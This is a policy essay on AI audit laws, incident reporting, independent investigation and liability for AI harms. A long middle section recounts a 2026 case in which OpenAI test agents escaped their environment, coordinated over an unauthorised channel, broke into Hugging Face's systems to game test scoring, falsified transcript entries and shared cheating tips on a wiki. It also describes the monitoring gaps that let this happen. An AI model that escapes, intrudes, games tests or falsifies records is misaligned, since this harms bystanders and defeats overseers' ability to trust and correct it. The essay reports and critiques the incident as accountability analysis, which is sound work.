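An early version of SB 243, California's first law on AI companions, would have required regular independent audits and a public summary of the results. Legislators removed the audit requirement in 2025. The industry group TechNet later wrote that legislators did so after companies had demonstrated the compliance burden and the risk of disclosing proprietary information. Early versions of that year's bills on the most advanced AI models and on AI in health care also contained audit requirements, but none of these requirements had become law by July 2026.

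OpenAI and Common Sense Media revived the idea early in 2026 with their ballot measure, which included annual audits at the audited company's expense. Child-safety groups objected to loopholes and to a company helping to write its own rules, and the sponsors put the measure on hold. Legislators then built on the measure's framework in SB 1119 and a twin bill, AB 2023.

The April draft of SB 1119 was stricter than the final law in several ways. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, it would have required operators to be audited every year and to send the report to the Attorney General, who would have written the rules for auditors. It would also have let qualified researchers study anonymised data from the audits.

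The California Chamber of Commerce and four other trade groups objected that month in CalChamber's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026). They argued that outside audits generally don't advance safety, and that auditors need clear standards, which don't exist for something as complex as a product's effect on children. No auditing firm could judge that effect, they said, because even academics who have spent their careers on the subject disagree. They also opposed sharing reports with researchers or advocacy groups, and wanted legislators rather than the Attorney General to define the audit.

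The argument about standards is partly right, because no auditor can reliably tell whether a companion has made a particular child lonelier. But an auditor can check whether notifications are off by default, whether the two-hour limit works and whether anyone tested the crisis protocol. The final audit mostly covers questions like these.

Opponents got much of what they wanted. Amendments on the Assembly floor, which LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026) dates to 17 and 28 August, replaced the annual audit cycle with a two-year one, put the audit rules in the statute and removed researchers' access. Oakland Privacy, a group that wanted the bill to cover adults as well, had also asked for two-year cycles, so not all the pressure for that change came from industry. AB 2023 went to the inactive file on 30 August, according to CalMatters' *AB 2023* (2026).

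### A registry for AI auditors

Industry groups had also opposed AB 1405, arguing that the AI auditing ecosystem was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standard procedures and rules for auditors' conduct. The Assembly committee concluded that the lack of this framework, which AB 1405 partly supplies, was the main obstacle to requiring audits, more so than any lack of interest in them.

The California law *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct an audit of an AI system's compliance with state law without registering. Auditors must list their certifications and the standards they apply, and keep their evidence for ten years. Anyone can report misconduct to the agency, which can remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case to the Attorney General.

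Applicants to the registry don't have to pass an exam or show any minimum experience, so registration isn't a licence. Auditors must follow "widely recognized industry standards" where appropriate ones exist, but there are few for companions.

SB 1119's unused version of section 21814 contained its own rules on independence. The version that should apply omits them, apparently because AB 1405 also has rules on independence. AB 1405's rules differ from the omitted ones in several ways.

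| | Unused version of section 21814 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment that depends on the result | Expressly banned | No express ban, but auditors can't have interests likely to impair their independence |
| Auditing one's own work | No specific rule | Banned |
| Moving between the two companies | No specific rule | No job talks during the audit; the operator's former staff must wait 12 months before auditing work they were responsible for |
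| Signature | Under penalty of perjury | A signed statement that the audit followed AB 1405 |
| Limits of the audit | The report describes its methods and the information reviewed | The report also lists what the auditor couldn't assess and any gaps in her access |

The last row is an improvement, because if an operator refuses access, the refusal will appear in the report. But SB 1119 doesn't require the operator to mention the refusal in its summary for the Attorney General.

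AB 1405's job restrictions also have a gap, because an auditor can start negotiating for a job with an operator within days of signing a favourable report on it. An earlier draft of the law would have barred auditors from joining an audited company for 12 months after the audit.

Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence and reporting rules if they follow their profession's own standards, which avoids duplicate rules. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken AB 1405, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. Accountants have long experience of checking controls but much less of judging whether a chatbot's crisis replies were tested well, so an operator should expect to need other experts on the audit team.

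The timetable causes a more serious problem, because the first child safety audits and the registry have the same deadline, 1 January 2029. To meet it, operators will have their audits in 2028, when there may be no registered auditors, and AB 1405's independence rules apply only to registered ones. The unused version's rules won't be in force either. The main protection in the first round may be SB 1119's definition of the auditor, which says only that it is an "independent third-party". The agency could reduce the problem by publishing its standards and opening registration in early 2028, and operators could agree to follow AB 1405 before they have to.

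### Voluntary verification and the objections to it

Newsom signed a third law, SB 813, on the same day as AB 1405. It creates a status, "independent verification organisation", for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria. Companies can pay such an organisation at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. No company has to hire one, and an operator can use an ordinary registered auditor for its child safety audit.

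Two weeks before the signing, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group that represents OpenAI and Microsoft among others, set out its opposition in *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). It argued that California should decide which uses of AI need outside checks before setting up a system for choosing the checkers. Other industry groups had opposed mandatory audits partly because no such system existed, so legislators who accepted both arguments could not have taken either step first.

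The alliance's objection about competence is stronger. Under SB 813, the agency must consider an applicant's expertise, but the applicant doesn't need past experience, accreditation or independently validated methods. An organisation with poor tests could therefore gain the state's approval and the credibility that comes with it. The alliance would prefer to build on national and international accreditation. That would be sensible where suitable schemes exist, though it would also benefit another of the alliance's members, the accounting firm EY, which sells audits.

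The alliance also worried that companies might feel pressure to buy supposedly voluntary audits to protect themselves in court. Under SB 813, if someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit to a standard "identified" under the law is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. The law doesn't explain who identifies a standard or how. The alliance asked for a clause stating that the lack of an audit can't by itself prove fault, but the final law doesn't include one. Companies could plausibly feel this pressure, but it may do some good, since those with the most to fear from lawsuits would have the strongest reason to get an audit.

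The alliance instead proposed risk management programmes and impact assessments, which companies carry out themselves. SB 1119 already requires a risk assessment, but if an operator assesses itself badly, its own assessment won't reveal the mistakes.

Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, defended it in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. He emphasised that the framework is voluntary and flexible, and that verification organisations will need appropriate expertise, credible methods and independence. These requirements respond to the charge that the law ignores competence, but whether they ensure it will depend on criteria that the agency hasn't written yet. McNerney added that California had to act because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to.

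Another supporter, the Alliance for Secure AI, argued that technical rules written into a statute soon go out of date, so a standing commission of experts should set and update them. Amendments on 24 August removed that commission, along with the state's duty to write safety standards. The law that passed therefore has a process for approving auditors but a much weaker one for deciding what they should measure.

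According to a California Legislature analysis, the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who authored AB 1405, compared AI audits to financial audits, which improve transparency and reduce risk in capital markets. But financial auditors check accounts against detailed accounting rules, and nobody has written comparable rules for AI companions.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people have had to get an independent audit of each tool every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8.

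In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students look for these audits on the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law, uses no such tool or has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. The researchers call this "null compliance".

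The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline went to the wrong place.

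The 17 potential cases are evidence of poor enforcement, because the reviewers looked at the same companies under the same law and differed only in diligence. But better enforcement would not fix the law's weak standards. Employers could still decide that their tools were outside the law, and the law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

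The effect of auditors' incentives is harder to separate from these problems. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb threshold in discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, auditors may have been lenient, or employers with bad results may have decided that the law didn't cover them. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people involved with the law for *Auditing Work* (2024) and found wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and software vendors.

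SB 1119 should avoid part of this problem because few companies exceed its revenue threshold. Each of them must send a summary to the Attorney General, who can easily notice if one is missing. But operators still decide first whether a general-purpose chatbot is a companion and whether a change increases the risk. The Attorney General could prevent some null compliance by asking every large chatbot company that doesn't plan an audit to explain why in writing.

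### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act is closer to California's law because it also concerns how a company handles risks. Article 37 requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it isn't fully positive, the company has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't.

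| | New York City | EU Digital Services Act | California's SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Employers that use certain hiring tools | Platforms and search engines with 45 million monthly EU users | Operators that admit children, with $500 million in revenue until 2032 |
| How often | Every year | At least every year | Every two years, and before some changes |
| What the auditor can examine | Data on who the tool selects | All relevant data and premises, with answers from the company | Necessary documentation |
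| What the public gets | A summary of the results | The report, with redactions | A high-level summary |
| Maximum penalty | $1,500 per violation | 6% of worldwide turnover | $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation |

The European Commission designated the first 19 services in April 2023, and their first audit reports came out late in 2024. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million over its paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to its data. The fine shows that the EU can enforce the law. But the audits can't have prompted the case, because the Commission opened it in December 2023 and published preliminary findings in July 2024.

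Unclear standards are a bigger problem for these audits than enforcement powers. An auditor can check whether an advertising archive exists and works, but will find it much harder to judge whether a platform has done enough about "systemic risks" such as harm to users' mental well-being, because there is no agreed standard for what is enough. The auditor may instead judge whether the company followed a reasonable process. SB 1119's audit has the same weakness for "severe" psychological harm, but its specific rules on memory, notifications and time limits are easier to check.

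CalChamber cited the EU law as a warning, writing that companies had spent millions of dollars on a small pool of qualified auditors and were stuck in a "continuous loop of auditing". It gave no figures for particular companies, and it was arguing against a draft that required annual audits. If a child safety audit cost $2 million every two years, a company at California's threshold would spend 0.2% of its revenue on it. The complaint about too few auditors is more worrying, because a shortage helps weak auditors find work.

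### Auditors whom the audited company pays

All three laws let the audited company choose and pay its auditor. An auditor who reports a serious failure may lose that client's next audit, and other companies may avoid her. Even without a bribe, that risk can lead her to give the company the benefit of the doubt in every close case.

The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Under the normal system, the auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did.

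For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their measurements. In the second year, they also paid more for accurate reports. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers made the changes together, the experiment can't show which mattered most. Pollution is also easier to measure twice than a companion's conduct, so rechecks might work less well under SB 1119.

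EU rules limit the problem but don't remove it. A firm can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row, or sell it consulting on the audited matters for a year before or after an audit. AB 1405 has no limit on how long an auditor can keep a client. Anthropic went further in a June 2026 policy framework, suggesting government or pooled funding for evaluators so that they don't depend financially on any one developer.

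California could try something similar with its new registry. The Government Operations Agency could collect a fee from each operator, assign a registered auditor at random and have a second auditor repeat part of a few audits each year. Legislators would have to change the law first, because SB 1119 lets operators choose their auditors and allows the Attorney General to see a full report only for cause, which rules out random checks.

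## Reporting and investigating incidents caused by agents

Auditors who visit on a schedule can't respond to a sudden failure. If an agent damages another company's systems a month after the auditors leave, someone has to notice, warn the people affected, find the cause and fix it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let outside researchers examine what the agents had done, and the terms of that access became as controversial as the findings.

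### From detection to correction

| Step | What happened after the intrusion | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July | Each company, through its own monitoring |
| Report | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July | OpenAI |
| Investigation | OpenAI investigated with the security firm CrowdStrike, and invited METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour | OpenAI, which also decided what the outsiders could examine |
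| Publication | OpenAI and METR published separate reports in August | Each wrote its own, but OpenAI could redact METR's |
| Correction | OpenAI changed its security, monitoring and training | OpenAI |

Detection went badly even though a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, as OpenAI disclosed in its technical report. Staff traced the alert to a cybersecurity test in which agents were using an internal service to communicate, and the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the service offline and fixed some weaknesses, then resumed testing on 7 July. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI received its next alert on 19 July, after Hugging Face had gone to the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

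The victim therefore announced the breach before the responsible company knew about it. A smaller victim might not have noticed at all. Legal deadlines help little because they usually start when the company discovers the incident, which gives a company with poor monitoring more time.

OpenAI's corrections include a rule to address its mistake in June. Staff who receive a serious alert are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The rule is sensible, but METR did not assess whether it would work because METR's terms excluded OpenAI's planned fixes.

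### What triggers a mandatory report

California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, define the term identically. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to a different group of companies and requires them to report a broader range of incidents.

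| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Article 73 of the EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of the most advanced models | Developers of the most advanced models | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Harm that triggers a report | Death or injury from a stolen or uncontrolled model, or a catastrophe | The same | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law |
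| Trigger without harm | A model deceives its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk | The same | None, except that a breach of rights may cause no physical or financial harm |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Urgent cases | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline in the comparison here | 10 days for a death, 2 days for critical infrastructure |

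According to the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. The 24-hour notice goes to an appropriate authority, such as the police, instead of the Office of Emergency Services. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to systems the Act classifies as high-risk, and the EU has postponed the high-risk rules, so the article will cover little before December 2027.

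None of these laws would require a report about most everyday agents. The shop's refund agent is not a frontier model and is probably not a high-risk system. The email agent that disclosed customer records would not be covered by these laws either, although EU data protection law generally requires companies to report a personal data breach within 72 hours.

Article 55 of the AI Act comes closer to covering incidents like the July intrusion. It requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) gives the deadlines as 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents. Those figures come from the EU's voluntary code of practice, while Article 55 itself requires a report "without undue delay".

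### Why SB 53 did not require a report

At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident the law lists require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The intrusion injured nobody and caused limited financial damage.

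That leaves deception by a model, which triggers a report only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. **The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring.** Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought this was arguable, because nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
2. **The deception happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.** The agents were in an evaluation, but its purpose was to measure hacking skill on set tasks. SB 53 doesn't exempt everything that happens during a test, so this condition was probably met.
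3. **The deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to satisfy, because a break-in with limited damage is a long way from mass injury or a billion-dollar loss.

They concluded that the law's application was unclear, which is a weaker claim than Snow's. The evidence on the first condition has since become stronger. METR's findings, published on 26 August, 16 days after the hearing, included cases of agents falsifying parts of their own records. On the third condition, OpenAI's technical report describes the abilities the agents demonstrated as "a critical shift in the security landscape". A prosecutor could quote that phrase, though it refers to hacking ability and the law's condition concerns the deception.

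SB 53's reporting rule is also circular, because a company must report only if it already knows that a model was deceptive and that the deception shows greater risk, which an investigation is supposed to find out. Even a mandatory report would contain little more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena recommend requiring brief reports on a much wider range of events, such as a serious loss of control that harms nobody, with fuller reports later, and giving officials powers to investigate. A simpler trigger would also help, such as requiring a report whenever a company's agent enters someone else's system without permission, which the company can usually establish within days.

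OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It had voluntarily disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion five days after the victim announced it. But it didn't disclose another incident, in which its agents exchanged tips on cheating in tests through a little-used German programming wiki for about two months. Independent researchers at Nightingale counted more than 15,000 edits by agents. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it in September.

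Two members of Congress had written to OpenAI after the July intrusion to ask about similar cases, and one of them said the company had refused to answer. The European Commission confirmed that it had received OpenAI's report on the wiki but didn't say when. OpenAI argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents and promised to publish its own framework. The industry does lack a standard, but that doesn't explain why the company left a direct question from Congress unanswered.

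### What METR proposed and what OpenAI agreed to

In late July, METR proposed that AI companies record every incident in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them. METR had documented 44 such incidents across several companies in an earlier report.

In an investigation of this kind, the researchers would establish what happened, including which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. The researchers would also look for the cause in the model's training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would remove it. The Decoder lists the access METR thought this would need, some of which OpenAI granted.

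| | METR's proposal | OpenAI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |
| Models | The ability to run every model involved | No queries to the main model |
| Records | Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' main message board |
| Staff | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers |
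| Training data | Searches for similar behaviour during training | Out of scope |
| Planned fixes | An assessment of whether they would work | Out of scope |

METR also suggested experiments in which developers retrain a model without part of its training data and check whether the behaviour disappears. These could provide much better evidence of a cause than transcripts can, but retraining a large model is expensive. METR accepted that a narrower first investigation could give the public basic facts sooner, and the investigation it was able to carry out was roughly of this kind.

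METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes its terms in detail. The investigators, two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to answer. These covered the models and instructions involved, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI also chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of its own infrastructure.

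OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report. METR could describe the scope and terms and say whether a redaction had removed something important. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, so METR paraphrased others.

METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It needed the models because, without them, three people working for six days would each have had to read about 72 transcripts a day, many of them millions of tokens long. The team delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the intrusion.

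### What the investigators could and could not establish

METR found that about 1,200 agents communicated through a channel OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of an unreleased research model and 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the channel for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in, although they recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical.

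METR also concluded that the agents' main motive was probably to learn how the test was scored, so that they could fool the scoring software on tasks they believed were impossible. Early accounts had described an attempt to steal the answers to the test. The motive affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would not stop an agent from attacking the scoring system.

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified entries, which showed the agent running one command when the system had run another. The examples METR found were small and obvious experiments. A hash chain, which reveals later changes to a log, would not have exposed the falsified entries because they were already false when the system recorded them.

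OpenAI's technical report appears to conflict with this finding. It acknowledges attempts to manipulate records but says that none OpenAI observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. The two reports may refer to different logs, but METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had agreed not to check its claims. An investigator with a wider remit could have settled the question quickly.

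To test whether its records were complete, METR took 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had sent them. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Most transcripts still had small gaps, and METR listed several things it could not rule out:

- It may have missed more subtle falsification, since a successful forgery would be hard to see.
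- Agents may have edited or deleted some messages or past records.
- A small share of the activity may have come from other models.
- GPT-5.6 Sol may have lied in its analysis of the transcripts.

The last possibility arises because METR used a model that took part in the attack to analyse it. METR didn't catch the model lying but wasn't confident that it would have. It did catch ordinary errors, including one analysis that left out a large amount of data and another that reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and once summarised a malicious act without making clear that it was malicious. Running a sample of the same transcripts through another company's model would have been a useful check. Readers commenting on an online copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of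 agents behavior*, asked whether OpenAI's terms allowed this.

### Whether the terms prevented a real inquiry

Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that a genuinely independent investigation was impossible under these terms. He compared this one to a plane crash inquiry in which someone has already destroyed the wreckage and investigators have a few days to read thousands of pages of logs. Representative Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope".

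David Krueger, who researches AI at the University of Montreal, criticised the relationship between the two organisations. METR relies on AI companies' goodwill for the access it needs to do its other work. Krueger wants dozens of people with no such relationship to investigate for as long as they need. METR's report supports his concern. The investigators acknowledge in it that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and deserve credit for disclosing the pressure, but readers can't tell which passages it changed.

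Others defended the arrangement. One reader pointed out that OpenAI had let the team return twice when the original two days were not enough. The team had first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR objected that the data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, and METR substantially revised its report. OpenAI also let the team run its analysis up to ten times faster. Another reader thought the result was much better than a report from OpenAI alone, and METR called the exercise "an excellent precedent".

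OpenAI said it refused queries to the main model because it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and its own researchers couldn't use it either. Restricting access to a model that has just attacked another company is reasonable, but OpenAI could have let investigators run it on an isolated computer under supervision. Without the model, METR couldn't replay the incident with changed details, as Järviniemi and colleagues did for the UK AISI incident, so it couldn't find out whether OpenAI's research model would have stopped short of some more serious harm.

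These terms allowed a real investigation of what the agents did, and METR's corrections to the early account are evidence of that. But they kept investigators from examining why the model behaved that way or whether OpenAI had been careless, the questions that matter most for holding the company to account. OpenAI granted more access on request, which improved the evidence about what the agents did but left those limits in place.

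Trade secrets are a weaker excuse for those limits than they seem. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute and formerly of OpenAI, notes that outside inspectors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board has the legal power to investigate plane crashes without an airline's permission. No comparable body exists for AI, and the verification organisations that California's SB 813 will approve have no right to enter a company after an incident.

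### Whether production guardrails would have caught the attack

OpenAI runs more safeguards in its public products than it did in this test. It had switched off its cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do. After the incident, it tested how some of the missing safeguards would have performed, and OpenAI reported three results:

- Its production classifiers would have flagged the agents' high-risk output as unsafe.
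- With the instructions and software that surround its public coding product, Codex, the models' tendency to attack outside infrastructure fell to less than 1% of its earlier level.
- Its "auto-review" system, in which another model checks risky actions before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested.

These results make it less likely that a customer using an OpenAI product would set off a similar attack. METR did not test the classifiers, but it also thought they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. However, the experiments on Codex and auto-review were preliminary, and OpenAI ran them itself after it knew what the attack looked like. OpenAI did not report a false-alarm rate for auto-review, and a reviewer that flags nearly everything would also have flagged this attack.

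A large reduction can still leave some risk when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. If the number of attackers had fallen a hundredfold, seven agents would have taken part instead of 700. The attack might then have failed, because each agent would have had fewer partners to share discoveries with, but we can't tell that from OpenAI's figure.

Flagging an attack doesn't stop it unless the software blocks the action or a person steps in. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but staff let the test continue. The company calculates that its new system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. A day is enough time to stop an attack if the team acts on the alert, which the 30-minute rule should make more likely.

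The safeguards also offer no protection during tests in which a company deliberately switches them off. In this incident, Hugging Face was a bystander to OpenAI's internal research, not a customer, and its protection depended entirely on how well OpenAI had isolated the agents.

### Staff who talk to outside evaluators

Outside investigators rely on employees to explain how a company collected its data and what its records leave out. METR found that the nine OpenAI researchers it spoke to were forthcoming. Whether employees are as forthcoming in future investigations will depend partly on what happens to those who speak openly.

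On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

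The three dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule while giving an evaluator information she needs. But the dismissals could silence other employees even if OpenAI had good grounds for them, because staff who don't know exactly what the three did wrong can't be sure what is safe to say. According to Nolan, unnamed employees had already told Reuters that executives pressed them to keep quiet about the wiki incident. OpenAI denied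 that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which doesn't answer an allegation about executives.

SB 53 protects some whistleblowers when they make disclosures to the state Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't mention private evaluators such as METR. Legislators could extend this protection to disclosures made to evaluators whom a company has invited to investigate. Companies could also agree in writing, before an investigation starts, on what employees may tell the investigators, and let someone outside the employee's chain of command decide any dispute. Employees would then know the rules before answering questions, and a company that dismissed someone for breaking a rule could point to it.

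## Liability and enforcement after harm

A person harmed by an AI system usually has to sue to get compensation, because an incident investigation can establish what the system did but can't compensate anyone. Regulators can also fine a company or order it to change its product.

### What a claimant has to prove

In a negligence claim, the claimant must show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused her damage. In a product liability claim, she must instead show that the product was defective, for example because of its design or a missing warning, and that the defect caused the damage. Under strict liability, she doesn't have to show that anyone was careless.

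| Element | A companion's conversation | An agent's act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty (negligence) | The company should have foreseen harm to this kind of user | It should have foreseen harm to people who never used the agent |
| Breach (negligence) | A reasonable company would have tested or monitored more | A reasonable company would have limited the agent's permissions |
| Defect (product liability) | The harm came from the design, not only from the ideas in the conversation | The act came from a fault in the product, not from the customer's instructions |
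| Causation | The person would not have come to harm without the chatbot | This agent did it, rather than another program or a person |
| Damage | Injury or death, since loneliness alone rarely counts | Often only lost money, which product liability usually leaves out |

A lawsuit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attacker. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Such a defence gives operators an incentive not to monitor conversations, because monitoring produces evidence that they knew about a danger.

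Causation is hardest to show for harms that build up slowly. Suppose a long-term study found that 5% of people became dependent on one version of a companion and 3% on another. Of every five dependent users of the first version, three would probably have become dependent anyway, so there is about a 40% chance that the design caused any particular user's dependence. Civil courts usually require more than 50%. If the first version had 500,000 users, its design would have made about 10,000 of them dependent, and none could win on that figure alone. A claimant who relies only on statistics can win only if the design more than doubled the risk. Otherwise she needs evidence about her own case, which usually means the chat records.

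### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which developed the app, along with its two founders and Google. She alleged that his interactions with a character based on *Game of Thrones* led to his death, and that the company recklessly released a dangerous product to teenagers.

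The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. According to AEI, it argued that courts had consistently dismissed similar claims against media and technology companies, including claims over suicides, and that users have a right to receive what the chatbot writes.

Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed on 21 May 2025, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). FOX 10 Phoenix's *Judge rejects AI chatbots' free speech defense following teen's death* reports that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output is speech "at this stage", but allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive that output. Futurism reports that she dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let the product liability claims proceed against all the defendants, including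 Google.

Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in it, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, rather than about ideas expressed in it. That distinction makes outside tests more useful to claimants, because a tester can show that an age check fails or a filter is missing without arguing about what a fictional conversation means.

The ruling didn't establish that the claimant's allegations were true, because a judge assumes they are at this stage, and a single trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts. FIRE, a free speech group, considers Conway's analysis "cursory". Its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* points out that the company had no automatic right to appeal at that stage. The law professor Goldman warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this might give claimants "false hope".

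In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle this case and several others without disclosing the terms, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or caused Setzer's death. The speech question also remains open. In October 2026, the widow suing over the Florida State shooting was still arguing that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

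### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists the claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release from one of the groups representing the parents, alleges that ChatGPT validated the sixteen-year-old's suicidal plans and gave him detailed instructions in his final hours.

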